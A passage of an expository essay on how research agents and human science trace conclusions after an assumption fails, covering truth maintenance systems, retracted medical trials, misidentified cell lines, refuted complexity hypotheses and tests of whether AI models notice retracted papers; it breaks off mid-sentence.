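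In the assumption-based version, each belief has a label that lists every minimal set of assumptions sufficient for it. A set E belongs in the label of a belief n if it meets three conditions:

- E and the recorded justifications J together imply n (E, J ⊢ n);
- E doesn't lead to a contradiction;
- no smaller part of E would be enough.

Suppose the agent has repeated its experiment with a second line of cells and found that the compound halves their growth too. Call this result C6, and let A4 be the assumption that these cells came from a breast tumour, as the supplier has authenticated. C2 now has a second justification, from C6 and A4. To find C2's label, the system takes one set of assumptions from each belief in a justification and merges them, then does the same for the next justification. C1 needs {A2} and A1 needs {A1}, which gives {A1, A2}. C6 and A4 give {A2, A4}. If the agent also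 pooled the two experiments, the merged set would be {A1, A2, A4}, but the system would discard it because {A1, A2} is already enough.

| Belief | Label at first | If A1 is ruled out | If A2 is ruled out instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | {A2} | {A2} | No set left |
| C6 | {A2} | {A2} | No set left |
| C2 | {A1, A2}, {A2, A4} | {A2, A4} | No set left |
| C3 | {A1, A2}, {A2, A4} | {A2, A4} | No set left |
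| C5 | { } | { } | { } |

The label { } means that C5 needs none of these assumptions. "No set left" means that the belief has lost all its support.

When the DNA test rules out A1, the system records {A1} as a "nogood", de Kleer's term for a contradictory set of assumptions, and deletes every set that contains it. C2 keeps {A2, A4}, so C2 and the plan for the mice are still supported. Doyle's system would reach the same result by switching C2 to its second justification. The agent could also see from the labels, before anything went wrong, that repeating the experiment did not protect C2 against a faulty plate reader. Both experiments used the same one, so A2 appears in both of C2's sets.

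Neither version records how strong the remaining support is. C2 has lost one of the two experiments that supported it, so an agent might reasonably still believe it but with less confidence, perhaps too little to start the work with mice yet.

Labels help with the failed mouse experiment too. With both cell lines on record and no DNA test yet, the prediction of slower growth has the label {A1, A2, A3}, {A2, A3, A4}. The result C4 makes both sets nogoods. Giving up A2 or A3 would resolve the conflict, as would giving up both A1 and A4. Giving up A1 alone would not, because the second cell line leads to the same failed prediction. McAllester points out that finding the smallest set of faults that explains an observation is useful in diagnosis. The answer depends on the quality of the recorded links, though, and here they treat the step from cells in a dish to tumours in an animal as certain.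 A careful agent would list that step as a separate assumption, so that it too could be considered a possible fault.

Removing a nogood is hard because the system may have to restore more specific nogoods that the removed one had replaced, and any label could change. De Kleer avoids this by attaching an extra assumption to any inference that someone might later withdraw. For the DNA test, this could be A5, the assumption that the lab tested the right vial. The test then shows only that A1 and A5 can't both be true, so {A1, A2} stays in C2's label, although the agent can't use it while it accepts A5. If the lab did test the wrong vial, the agent rules out A5 and can rely on A1 again.

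### What each version costs

McAllester reports that a basic version of Doyle's approach, without out-lists, can work out the consequences of a set of premises in time proportional to the total size of the stored rules, provided the rules have a simple form. In exchange for this speed, it misses some valid conclusions. If one rule says that Q follows from P and another says that Q follows from not-P, then Q must be true, but a system that applies one rule at a time won't conclude Q until it learns whether P is true. A research agent could therefore needlessly withdraw a conclusion that doesn't depend on the doubtful assumption.

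Out-lists add to the computation. According to de Kleer, resolving one contradiction often creates others, and a belief may switch between IN and OUT many times before the system settles. Some loops of defaults have no stable labelling. The simplest is a statement to be believed only if it isn't believed. Such loops can keep the program running forever, and detecting them takes a lot of computation.

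De Kleer's version answers questions faster once it has built the labels, since it only has to check whether one set contains another. But the labels can grow exponentially when results are replicated, which is good scientific practice. Suppose a conclusion rests on 20 results, each supported by two experiments, and each experiment depends on one assumption of its own. That takes only 40 assumptions and 41 justifications. The conclusion follows from any choice of one experiment per result, so its label contains 2²⁰ sets, or just over a million. With 30 results it would contain over a billion.

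De Kleer considered his system practical even with a thousand assumptions because, in many problems, contradictions among a few assumptions rule out most combinations. He also thought it hard to construct a problem that makes the system consider every combination. McAllester disagrees, saying that this worst case is easy to produce even with simple rules that contain no loops. He still considers the exponential method worthwhile in applications where the labels stay small. A project with many replicated results and few contradictions looks like a poor fit for this method. An agent that mainly needs to find what depended on A1 can follow the justifications forward from A1, as Doyle's system does, without storing every alternative.

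Doyle's system came six years before the AGM theory. Almeida and Casals argue that people who build agents can still learn from the programs of that period. The designers of those programs paid attention to speed and to updating step by step, but had no systematic account of what makes a revision rational. AGM supplied one, though its operations are intractable in the worst case.

### Justifications have to be complete

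A truth maintenance system doesn't examine what a statement means. It treats "the cells come from a breast tumour" as a symbol like A1, linked to other statements only where the problem solver reports a link. Reporting these links took the circuit program little extra work, because it derived each fact by applying an explicit rule to stored facts, which also gave it the justification.

Research rarely produces such records. An agent that reads a plot, recalls two papers and writes "the compound slows breast cancer" has drawn an inference without listing what it depends on. If the agent later gives the growth readings and the plate reader as its reasons but omits the origin of the cells, the system will wrongly keep C2 when A1 falls. If the agent instead cites its whole log as support for every conclusion, to be safe, the system will needlessly withdraw C5 along with C2.

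De Kleer calls it crucial that two statements of the same fact share one node, but he leaves this to the problem solver. An agent might write "breast tumour cells" on one page of its notes and "mammary carcinoma line" on another. If these become separate nodes, the agent can withdraw one and go on reasoning from the other. De Kleer also concedes that it can be difficult to decide which assumptions to create. The agent would have needed a node for the cells' origin before anyone had reason to doubt it.

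Some recent memory systems for AI agents build on the same idea and face the same difficulty. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, describe theirs as a truth maintenance system for memories written in ordinary language. For their tests, they took the links between memories from the annotated test cases. They leave inferring such links from raw text to future work.

### Software builds and derived tables

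Programmers rely on dependency records every day. A build tool turns a large program's many source files into a finished product through a series of intermediate files. For each file it produces, the tool has a record of the inputs and the command that makes it. When a programmer edits a source file, the tool reruns only the commands that depend on that file, directly or through other files. If someone forgets to declare an input, the tool can miss an update and leave an outdated file in place. Programmers often respond by deleting all the generated files and rebuilding.

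Databases use the same principle for tables derived from other tables. Suppose one table lists the growth reading for each dish, a second lists the tissue each cell line came from, and a third stores the average growth for each tissue. When someone corrects the tissue of one cell line, the database can recompute the averages for the old and new tissues and keep the rest. Wang and colleagues draw this comparison and note that a changed row invalidates exactly the derived tables that depend on it. The query that defines a derived table has to name the tables it reads, so writing the query also records the dependencies.

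Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Memory in Language Agents*, also connect truth maintenance with reliable software builds, and they calculate the loss from rebuilding too much. In their example, a joint release depends on a completed implementation in one project and a valid audit receipt in another. Each is equally likely to exist or not, and then the receipt turns out to be invalid. Keeping the old plan has an expected loss of 1/4. Updating only the receipt brings the loss to zero. Resetting both projects gets the release decision right but repeats finished work half the time, for an expected loss of 1/8, half that of keeping the old plan. The sizes of these losses follow from weights that the authors chose.

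Besides keeping complete records, build tools and databases have the advantage that rebuilding is deterministic, at least in a well-designed system, meaning that the same inputs and command give the same output. Once the tool has found the outdated files, it can repair them mechanically. A build tool can also compare a rebuilt file with the old version and stop if they are identical, since nothing further down can have changed.

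A language model that redoes an interpretation offers neither guarantee. *MemShift* (Xu, Zhang et al., 2026) tested what happens when a model has to rebuild a stored conclusion. The stored items included a person's "important contacts", which the person had defined as anyone with at least a certain number of one-off meetings within a certain period. In one comparison, the person changed some of these definitions. A memory system that detected nearly every change and had the model work out the affected items again was right for 6.7% of them, compared with 7.5% for a system that never detected the change. None of four open-weight models rebuilt more than 25% of the changed values correctly, while exact recomputation got at least 91% right.

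The four models were small (8 to 20 billion parameters) and worked from a limited selection of the records. A stronger Claude model that could see all the relevant records came close to exact recomputation. The small models also did much better when they wrote a program to compute the answer instead of answering directly. So language models can rebuild some conclusions reliably, especially those they can turn into code.

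Every item in that test had a correct answer that a program could check. C1 is similar, because a script can calculate the change in growth from the readings and run again whenever they change. C2 requires a judgement about how much an experiment on cells can show about a disease, and two competent researchers could disagree about it given the same data. If an agent reconsiders C2 and words it a little more cautiously, comparing files can't determine whether the plan for the mice needs to be reviewed. A dependency record can still direct the agent to C2, but the agent has to judge C2 again itself.

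## How human science has handled fallen assumptions

Citations give published science a rough record of which papers build on which. A citation shows that one paper mentions another, but not which of the citing paper's conclusions would fail if the cited paper proved wrong. No program follows these links, so readers, editors and later authors have to do it. Several studies have measured how often they do, and research agents can be compared against those results.

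### Retracted trials in medical reviews

A meta-analysis uses an explicit formula to combine the results of several trials into one estimate. When a journal retracts one of the trials, anyone with the data can remove that trial and recompute the estimate.

In *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025) collected 1,330 retracted randomised trials, screened the papers that cited them, and found 847 systematic reviews whose meta-analyses included at least one of these trials. Sixty trained student volunteers extracted the data. The team could exactly reproduce 3,902 of the original meta-analyses, and then reran each one without the retracted trials.

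Statistical significance changed in 16.0% of the meta-analyses. The direction of the effect changed in 8.4%, so that a treatment that had appeared to help now appeared to harm, or the reverse. Both changed in 3.9%, and neither changed in about four out of five. By these two measures, discarding every meta-analysis that contained a retracted trial would have been unnecessary in most cases, but ignoring the retractions would have missed an update in roughly a fifth.

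How much a result changed depended on what else supported it. The typical meta-analysis contained one retracted trial, which made up about a sixth of its studies, and small meta-analyses changed more often than large ones. In 5% of the affected meta-analyses, journals had retracted every trial. One of these came from a 2006 review of drugs against nausea after surgery. It had pooled eight trials and found that droperidol caused no more dizziness than a placebo. With all eight retracted, the question was open again. A 2014 guideline that drew on this review had called the safety of such drugs "well established".

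Xu and colleagues also found that 157 guideline documents used evidence from the 68 reviews that retracted trials had substantially distorted. Those documents need checking, though some will turn out to be fine. The same 2006 review also compared droperidol with another drug. That comparison shrank from 19 trials to three and its result changed direction, but the 2014 guideline had never used it.

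Review authors often had no way of knowing. Half of the trials stood for more than 21 months before their retraction. But 38% of the reviews appeared after at least one of their trials had already been retracted, and Xu and colleagues report that most of the affected reviews never issued a correction. (AI systems use retracted papers too.)

Results are somewhat better in prominent journals. Graña Possamai and colleagues (2025) studied 50 reviews from the 25 leading general medical journals and recomputed 166 meta-analyses. According to a summary by their research institute, CRESS, significance changed in 11%, and 96% of the new estimates stayed within the original margin of error. Even so, 68% of the reviews had reported incorrect results in their abstracts, and in 14% the correction would have changed the abstract's clinical meaning.

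*Beyond retractions*, BMJ Group's published reply to Xu and colleagues, objects that formal retractions are only a small part of the problem, because many flawed trials are never retracted. The objection is fair, and it matters for the comparison with agents. In every case these two studies counted, a journal had already noticed and announced the fault, so the failures were all in tracing and repairing its effects afterwards.

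### Citations after a retraction or a failed replication

Few fields can recompute their conclusions this neatly, so most studies look at citations instead. In *Continued use of retracted papers*, Hsiao and Schneider (2022) took 7,813 retracted papers in PubMed, the main index of biomedical research, and extracted the sentences that cited them from a large collection of open-access articles. Of the 13,252 sentences in articles published after the calendar year of the retraction, only 722 (5.4%) acknowledged the retraction.

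Publicity seems to help a great deal in getting retractions noticed. Hsiao and Schneider's review of earlier work includes a study of the 1998 paper that linked the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine to autism, which *The Lancet* fully retracted in 2010. The study found that 72% of citations to the paper from 2011 to 2018 mentioned the retraction. Most retracted papers get no such publicity, and an author who saved the PDF years ago may never see the notice.

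Papers can also rely on a bad result without citing its source. Another study that Hsiao and Schneider describe took a single retracted paper and found 35 later papers that described its methods or results. It then examined 161 papers that cited those 35, and 23 of them relied on information from the retracted paper without citing it. The mouse plan, C3, similarly depends on the origin of the cells without mentioning them.

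A failed replication is a weaker signal than a retraction, since nobody withdraws the original paper and the replication might be at fault. Clark, Connor and Isch (2023), in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, followed 228 psychology papers that had failed to replicate. They modelled how citations to these papers normally rise and fall with age, then compared citations after the failed replication with what the model predicted without it. Predicted citations were 20.82 with the failure and 24.09 without it, a drop of 14%, and the gap widened over time.

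Clark and colleagues summarise four earlier studies that found weaker effects, all with smaller samples of failed replications. Two used the same large replication project and found differences in the expected direction that were too small to be statistically significant. A third followed five papers and found small declines in favourable citations. The fourth, by Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, compared papers that failed to replicate with papers that succeeded. The research digest *Pandora's Box* (2021) reports that the papers that failed had more citations to begin with, and that the difference did not change after the replications were published. Only 12% of later citations to these papers acknowledged the failure.

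These results conflict less than they seem to, because a 14% decline is easy to miss in a small sample, and Clark and colleagues had the largest sample. But their study lacked a comparison group of papers that nobody tried to replicate. Psychologists became more sceptical of many older findings during those years, which could also have reduced citations. The safest reading is that a failed replication slowly reduces citations by a small amount.

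Citation counts are also only a partial measure of reliance. Some authors cite a paper to criticise it, so approving citations have probably fallen by more than 14%. Others cite it for background that their argument doesn't need, and some rely on it without citing it. The larger problem is that a falling count only shows that *new* papers rely on the finding less. A paper from 2010 that built on a finding discredited in 2015 keeps its reference list and its conclusion. Citation counts can't show whether anyone went back to that conclusion, which is the question that matters here.

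### Misidentified cell lines

Many real cell lines have been mislabelled, like the breast tumour cells in the worked example. In *The ghosts of HeLa*, Horbach and Halffman (2017) set out to count the papers that had used such cells. They started with an official register and kept only the 451 cell lines with no known genuine stock, so anyone who had used those lines had used the wrong cells.

For 255 of the lines, they then found the article that first announced the line and collected every paper that cited it. They also searched titles, abstracts and keywords for the names of all 451 lines. The name search returned some unrelated articles, since one line is called WISH and another OF, so they read random samples of 100 articles and adjusted the search until the systematic errors were gone. They ended up with 32,755 articles and estimate that at most 10% of these don't belong. The true number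 is probably higher, because many papers name their cells only in the methods section, which neither search covered. Other papers had cited these articles more than 500,000 times.

Researchers sometimes kept repeating an error after it had been discovered. A cell line called ALVA-31 was introduced in 1993 as a new line of prostate cancer cells, but in 2001 researchers found that it was identical to an older prostate cancer line, PC-3. Horbach and Halffman found 22 later articles that referred to ALVA-31. Twenty of them had used the cells, the most recent in 2016, and only two mentioned the error.

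Many conclusions may survive in this case, because the replacement cells were also prostate cancer cells. But one team had repeated its ALVA-31 experiment in PC-3 to check that the result didn't depend on the peculiarities of ALVA-31, and so had unknowingly tested the same cell line twice. In terms of de Kleer's labels, the team believed that two separate sets of assumptions supported its conclusion when there was only one. A record of what each experiment depended on would not have shown this until someone added that the two lines were the same.

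The consequences were probably worse with a group of cell lines that researchers thought came from the thymus, an organ of the immune system, but that came from a liver cancer. Of 69 articles that referred to them, 43 appeared after the report that exposed the mistake.

Nobody has worked out how many conclusions in the 32,755 articles are wrong. Someone would have to read each article and decide, as with C1 and C2, which claims depend on the tissue and which would hold for any human cell. Horbach and Halffman note that most reform efforts concern future experiments, and that journals rarely use corrections or retractions to flag past experiments.

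### Beta-blockers before surgery

The history of one medical guideline shows what can happen when a fallen assumption affects decisions about patients. Beta-blockers slow the heart, and doctors hoped that starting them before an operation would prevent heart attacks. In 1999 a Dutch team reported the first of the DECREASE trials. Among patients having high-risk vascular surgery, 2 of the 59 who took a beta-blocker died of cardiac causes, compared with 9 of the 53 who didn't. In 2008 POISE, a much larger trial with 8,351 patients, found fewer heart attacks with beta-blockers but more strokes and deaths. The leader of the DECREASE trials chaired the committee that wrote the European Society of Cardiology's guideline of August 2009, which nevertheless recommended the drugs for many high-risk patients.

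In November 2011 his hospital, the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, dismissed him for breaches of academic integrity, which he said were unintentional. The guideline stayed in place. In July 2013 Bouri and colleagues published a meta-analysis in the journal *Heart* that left out all the DECREASE trials. In the remaining nine trials, with 10,529 patients, starting a beta-blocker raised the risk of death within 30 days by 27%. The following month, the European and American heart societies said doctors should not start the drugs routinely. A revised European guideline, which only says doctors may consider them for certain patients, came out in August 2014, nearly three years after the dismissal.

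In January 2014 two of Bouri's co-authors, Cole and Francis, estimated in the *European Heart Journal* that the guideline might have caused as many as 800,000 deaths in Europe over five years. The journal soon took the article down, saying it had not been peer-reviewed. The estimate multiplies the 27% by the number of operations, the usual death rate and the share of doctors who followed the guideline, all of which are poorly known. The 27% is also uncertain, since its 95% confidence interval runs from 1% to 60%, and at the lower end there would be hardly any excess deaths.

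Most of the patients in the remaining trials came from POISE, whose doctors gave a high dose beginning a few hours before surgery. The 2009 guideline advised a low dose beginning at least a week before. Wijeysundera and colleagues, who reviewed the evidence for the 2014 American guideline, concluded that without DECREASE there was too little data to judge beta-blockers started two or more days ahead. Losing DECREASE therefore removed the evidence that the recommended treatment worked, but left open whether it did. Bouri and colleagues had good reason to want the recommendation withdrawn, since doctors need evidence of benefit to start a drug. But an estimate of how many people the recommendation killed requires evidence about the recommended treatment, and POISE tested a different one.

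### Theorems that name their assumptions

Biologists and doctors have to reconstruct what depended on a fallen assumption. In one branch of theoretical computer science, the assumption is part of the theorem. The field is called fine-grained complexity, and it studies how fast the best possible algorithm for a problem can be. Researchers can rarely prove that no faster algorithm exists, so they prove conditional results from a few standard hypotheses. Two of the most important were:

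- the 3SUM hypothesis, that no algorithm can decide whether three of n given numbers add up to zero in time n^(2−ε), for any fixed ε above zero;
- the all-pairs shortest paths (APSP) hypothesis, that no algorithm can find the shortest routes between all pairs of n points in a network in time n^(3−ε).

The evidence for these assumptions was mostly that many people had tried and failed to disprove them. In Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), the computer scientist Bill Gasarch published notes from two years earlier that openly acknowledge this. The notes add that P ≠ NP is more convincing because of a theorem that a fast algorithm for one problem would give fast algorithms for a vast class of others, and that 3SUM has no theorem of this kind.

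*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted both hypotheses in October 2026, with algorithms that take time n^1.9992 for 3SUM and n^2.9995 for shortest paths. The hypotheses had ruled out any improvement in the exponent, so even these small ones were enough. Anthropic's model Claude discovered the central algorithm and checked the main results in Lean, a program that verifies proofs. Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and extended the algorithm. The practical gain is negligible for now. With a million numbers, the new 3SUM exponent saves about 1%, before counting the algorithm's enormous constant factors.

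The direction of a proof determines what happens to a result when the assumption behind it falls. Suppose someone has shown how to turn any fast algorithm for problem B into a fast algorithm for 3SUM. This is called a reduction from 3SUM to B, and it makes B "at least as hard as 3SUM". While the 3SUM hypothesis stood, it followed that B had no fast algorithm. Now that 3SUM has a fast algorithm, nothing follows about B. For example, the problem of finding three points on a common line among n points in the plane has lost its lower bound of about n² but has not gained a faster algorithm, so whether a faster one exists is open. If there are reductions in both directions, the problems are equivalent, and the new algorithm carries over. Tree edit distance, a way of comparing branching structures such as folded RNA, is equivalent to APSP, so it can now also be solved in time n^2.9995.

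Here the theorems are conditional, so losing support is clearly different from being refuted, a distinction that took a careful argument for C2. *Unconditional Boolean Dynamic Lower Bounds from Disjointness* (2026) describes the affected chains of reductions as intact "but with no valid source of hardness". An old paper that proves "if the 3SUM hypothesis holds, B needs quadratic time" is still correct and needs no retraction.

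Alman and Vassilevska Williams traced many of the consequences in the same paper that announced the refutation. They sorted dozens of problems into those that can now be solved faster and those that only lose their evidence of hardness, and explained why some other hypotheses were unaffected. They also noted that their algorithm refutes three conjectures about multiplying a matrix by vectors that arrive one at a time, but only when the advance hint it receives is very thin. The main lower bounds that use those conjectures concern much thicker hints, so the refutation doesn't affect them.

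Both 3SUM and APSP reduce to a problem about finding triangles in sparse networks. Many researchers thought it especially safe to assume that this problem was hard, because its hardness followed from either of two apparently separate hypotheses, one about 3SUM and one about APSP. The new algorithm solves a lopsided version of the problem directly, which refutes both hypotheses.

### Finding new support

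When the hypothesis behind a bound falls, a researcher can try to prove the bound from another hypothesis. Fischer (2026) did this within weeks for 19 problems in *Beyond 3SUM-Hardness for Geometric Problems*, partly because colleagues were about to teach the old bounds.

One of the 19 is the problem of deciding whether a rod can move past n obstacles from one place to another. The original proof turns a 3SUM problem into three parallel walls with small holes in them. The rod is too long to get through unless three holes line up, and the holes are placed so that this happens exactly when the 3SUM problem has a solution. Fischer observed that the argument works for any number of walls. With four walls, the rod gets through when the original set contains four evenly spaced numbers, such as 5, 7, 9 and 11. The bound then follows from the k-AP hypothesis, which says that for k of four or more,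 no algorithm can find k evenly spaced numbers in a set of numbers up to N in time N^(2−ε). The technique that broke 3SUM did not seem to extend to four terms, and as a further precaution, the new proofs needed the hypothesis to hold for only one value of k.

The replacement lasted about a month. In November, *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False* (Fischer, 2026) refuted a different hypothesis, and a known reduction extended the refutation to k-AP for every k. The precaution did not help, because all versions of the hypothesis were refuted at once. The result came almost entirely from two AI models, ChatGPT Astra 6 and Claude Opus 5.5. Fischer lists the results that lose their basis, including the geometry bounds from October, and notes that some bounds in database theory survive because they use a weaker hypothesis.

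The refutation of a third major assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), was less disruptive. Under ETH, the time needed to solve 3SAT, the problem of deciding whether a certain kind of logical formula with n variables can be made true, grows at least as fast as 2^(εn) for some fixed ε above zero. OpenAI announced a refutation on 26 October, and Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) followed a day later. But the new algorithms are only slightly faster than ETH allows. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) point to a weaker hypothesis from 1990, the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which rules out only times as low as 2^(n^(1−ε)) and is consistent with the new algorithms.

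They then prove a general rule for moving old results onto the new hypothesis. If a reduction turns a 3SAT formula of size s into an instance of another problem of size about s^b, the new hypothesis rules out solving that problem in time 2^(L^(1/b−ε)), where L is the size of the instance. The old reductions can be reused unchanged, but the resulting bounds are slightly weaker. For 3SAT on formulas that can be drawn without crossing lines, b is 2, so a bound with √n in the exponent becomes one with n^(1/2−ε). This is about as close as research gets to rerunning a software build, although bounds that depended on a logarithmic factor in the exponent lose that factor.

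| Result | Original assumption | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tree edit distance needs about n³ steps | APSP, equivalent | False, as a faster algorithm exists |
| Finding three points on a line needs about n² steps | 3SUM, one direction only | Open |
| Moving a rod past obstacles needs about n² steps | 3SUM, then k-AP | Open, after losing both |
| 3SAT without crossing lines needs time exponential in about √n | ETH | Slightly weaker bound under the Satisfiability Hypothesis |

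Lists like this go out of date. Alman and Vassilevska Williams's result covered three numbers that add up to zero, and they explained why they could not extend it to four or more. Six weeks later, *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)* (Chan, Itakura and colleagues, 2026) refuted the corresponding hypothesis for every odd number of terms. Some authors now write with such refutations in mind. *Precedence Constraint Scheduling on a Fixed Number of Machines* (2026) states the exact assumption behind each of its lower bounds and avoids relying on ETH or its stronger variant.

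Mathematicians had large advantages over the biologists. Their theorems state the assumption, the refutations became widely known within days, and an expert can check a reduction without a laboratory. Nobody has yet counted how many of the hundreds or thousands of affected papers have been re-examined, so the field as a whole may have been slower than the few specialists who responded quickly.

Some decisions that depended on the hypotheses were also never written down. Fischer describes hardness hypotheses as signposts that show researchers where not to look. A computer scientist who dropped a geometry problem in 2015 because it was at least as hard as 3SUM made a reasonable decision that has now lost its justification. Probably no paper records that decision, and only the person who remembers why they stopped could reopen it.

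## Whether AI systems notice that a paper has been retracted

A retraction should be the easiest sign of a fallen assumption to notice, because the journal announces it and usually gives a reason, and public databases list it. An agent that misses retractions will probably miss subtler signs too, so retracted papers are a useful test of the first of the four steps, noticing that an assumption has fallen.

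### Models answering from memory

Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues (2025), in *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?*, collected 217 papers that had drawn heavy attention in the news and on social media, to give the model its best chance of recognising their problems. Journals had retracted most of the papers, and the rest had corrections, official warnings or serious public criticism. In September 2024, the team gave ChatGPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, each paper's title and abstract and asked it to grade the research, 30 times per paper. None of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or a relevant error, and 73% of the papers received an average grade between 3 ("internationally excellent") and 4 ("world leading").

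Two further entries contained a retraction notice instead of an abstract because of a data error. They averaged 1.01 and 1.13, so the model seems to have responded to a retraction notice when one was in its input.

The team also extracted 61 claims from the retracted papers and asked the model ten times whether each was true. The model answered positively about two-thirds of the time and called a claim false only 1% of the time. A positive answer can be correct, since other studies may support the same claim. But the model also endorsed a claim about the earliest known cheetah species that comes from a paper retracted in 2012 and depends on a single forged fossil. Its answers were more cautious on prominent health topics, and it consistently expressed doubt about five claims, three of them about COVID-19.

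Neither task included a question about retraction. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, asked three open-weight models directly whether 161 of the same famous papers had been retracted. All had been, at least nine months before the models' training data ended. GPT OSS 120B identified 29 as retracted (18%), Gemma 3 27B identified 25 (16%) and DeepSeek R1 identified 19 (12%).

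The models mostly recognised the same papers. All three were right about the same 14 papers and wrong about the same 125, so asking all of them would have caught 36 papers, only seven more than asking the best one. When a model answered "no", it often explained that the title and abstract didn't mention a retraction, as though it had only searched the text it was given. When it correctly answered "yes", it usually got the reason wrong.

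False alarms were rare. Thelwall gave the models the full text of 34,070 sound articles. About half of the responses were unusable, and about 0.1% of the rest (55) wrongly called an article retracted, some with detailed invented notices. Even this rate is a problem, because retractions are also rare. Suppose an agent checks 10,000 papers, of which 20 are retracted. At the rates in this study, it would correctly flag about three papers and wrongly flag about 11.

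Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* describes an experiment in which Konradin Metze and colleagues gave 21 chatbots a list of 132 publications. Fifty were retracted papers by Joachim Boldt, a German researcher with a record number of retractions, 50 were papers by Boldt that still stood, and the rest were by other people named J. Boldt. On average, the chatbots identified fewer than half of the retracted papers. They also wrongly flagged almost 18% of Boldt's unretracted papers and about 4.5% of those by his namesakes. The most likely explanation is that the models associated the name with retraction without knowing which papers had been retracted. An agent that relied on them would needlessly withdraw many conclusions.

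A model can't easily compensate by judging the papers itself. In a follow-up, Thelwall asked Gemma whether the articles in the sound set contained "clear errors" of method, and in every journal at least 97% of its answers were yes.

### Questions that lead to a retracted paper

In *AI misuse of retracted literature*, Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested three chatbots on 93 retracted stem cell papers. They turned each paper's conclusion into a question of the form "Which study concludes that...?"

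| Chatbot | Answers based on a retracted paper | Answers that mentioned the retraction | Answers with an invented reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 74 | 46 or 47 (the paper gives both) | 5 |
| Grok 3 | 69 | 32 | 15 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1 | 0 | 82 |

Between them, the chatbots used 84 of the 93 papers. Using them was correct because the questions asked for those papers, but the chatbots often failed to warn the reader that the papers had been retracted. ChatGPT gave a warning in nearly two-thirds of the answers that used a retracted paper, and Grok in just under half. DeepSeek used only one retracted paper because it invented a reference nearly every time. None of the three called any of 20 sound papers retracted.

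ChatGPT did far better in this test than in the grading test, where it never mentioned a retraction. This test used a larger model, and each question pointed to one study. Yao and colleagues don't establish which difference mattered, or how much the chatbots relied on searching the web.

### Why the notice goes missing

A model may miss a retraction because its training data is older than the notice. This will always affect the newest retractions, but it explains little of the results above, since only eight of the 217 papers in the grading test first drew serious criticism after the model's training data ended.

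A second cause is that the retraction notice is often stored apart from the paper. Journals usually publish it as a separate document, and copies of the original paper remain on other websites. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (Gracia, 2026) estimates that peS2o, a public collection of scientific text for training models, contains about 12,200 of the 38,422 retracted papers checked. For 79% of a sample, nothing in the collection mentioned the retraction. A model trained on that text would learn the papers' findings without seeing that they had been retracted.

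Gracia also tested whether models can use such information, though with corrections to European Union laws instead of retractions. Shown the original and corrected wording side by side, five models picked the corrected one 53% of the time, little better than chance. When labels showed the dates and which version was the correction, the four larger models picked it 99–100% of the time. There is reason for some caution about the exact figures, because an AI model did all the readings and Gracia co-founded a company that sells related tools. But the two misfiled notices in the grading test fit the same pattern. So do three retracted articles with "RETRACTED:" in their titles that were mistakenly included in Thelwall's set of sound articles, which the models identified in eight of nine answers.

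The third cause is that the systems don't check whether the paper has been retracted. A lookup would catch most known retractions. Gracia drew 400 papers at random from the Retraction Watch database, and OpenAlex, a free catalogue of research, contained 397 of them and flagged 392 as retracted. But the Retraction Watch database is incomplete. Retraction Watch co-founder Ivan Oransky told MIT Technology Review that a comprehensive one would take more resources than anyone has.

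An agent also has to read the retraction notice to decide how much of its earlier work to revisit, because a flag alone doesn't give the reason for the retraction. Among the retracted papers that Gracia matched in peS2o, 27% of the notices cited errors or unreliable results, but 11% cited plagiarism and 10% duplicate publication. A plagiarised result may be sound, and the agent may only need to cite the original.

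### Tools that search

A search tool removes the first cause if its index is up to date. It removes the second only if the search returns the notice, or a marked copy, along with the paper. It doesn't remove the third, because searching for papers on a topic is different from checking whether each one has been retracted.

MIT Technology Review's *AI models are using material from retracted scientific papers* (2025) describes a test of research tools on questions based on 21 retracted papers about medical imaging. Consensus cited 18 of the papers, Ai2 ScholarQA 17, Perplexity 11 and Elicit five, all without a warning. Consensus then added retraction data from several sources, and in a second test two months later it cited only five. The sample is small, and the company may have changed other things too, but the drop suggests that checking for retractions makes a large difference.

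In *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works?*, the librarian Aaron Tay compared how AI tools handled a famous retraction and one that had received almost no attention. (In retrieval-augmented generation, software finds documents and adds them to the model's prompt.) The Deep Research tools from OpenAI and Google, which search the general web, flagged both. Ai2 Scholar QA flagged only the famous one, probably because other papers had discussed its retraction. Undermind flagged only the obscure paper, whose title in its index included the word "RETRACTED", while the famous paper's title did not. In other tools, the index marked a paper as retracted but the written answer left this out.

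In mid-2025, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues ran a broader test of the free versions of nine AI tools, using 15 retracted papers (*Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, 2026). Ten were the most cited retracted papers and five were recent retractions. For each paper, the team requested an overview of the topic, a list of relevant articles and a summary of the paper, and asked whether it had been retracted and why. ChatGPT 5 did best, answering all five requests correctly for eight papers. SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus, the three tools designed for research, didn't do so for any paper. Each tool included between two and eight of the 15 papers in its overview or list without a warning.

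The scoring was strict, and a tool that called a paper "heavily criticised" got no credit. A tool that left a retracted paper out of its overview may simply not have found it. All these tests are more than a year old, and none included a system newer than ChatGPT 5, so agents in late 2026 may well do better.

Research agents face a further difficulty because they save papers and reread them later. MSK Library's *Retractions, AI, and the Risks of Biomedical Misinformation* describes a case where SciSpace had apparently stored a copy from before the retraction. Asked whether the article had been retracted, it replied that this was "not discussed in the paper". Chatbots may also overlook a retraction marked on the paper itself. When Tay uploaded a PDF with "RETRACTED" stamped across the page to several chatbots and asked for a summary, none mentioned the stamp. An agent therefore needs to look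 up a saved paper's status again before relying on it later in a project.

### A score for relying on retracted papers

Chauhan (2026), in *Dead Science Walking*, proposes that tests of AI scientists should penalise them for relying on retracted work, using a retraction-aware score:

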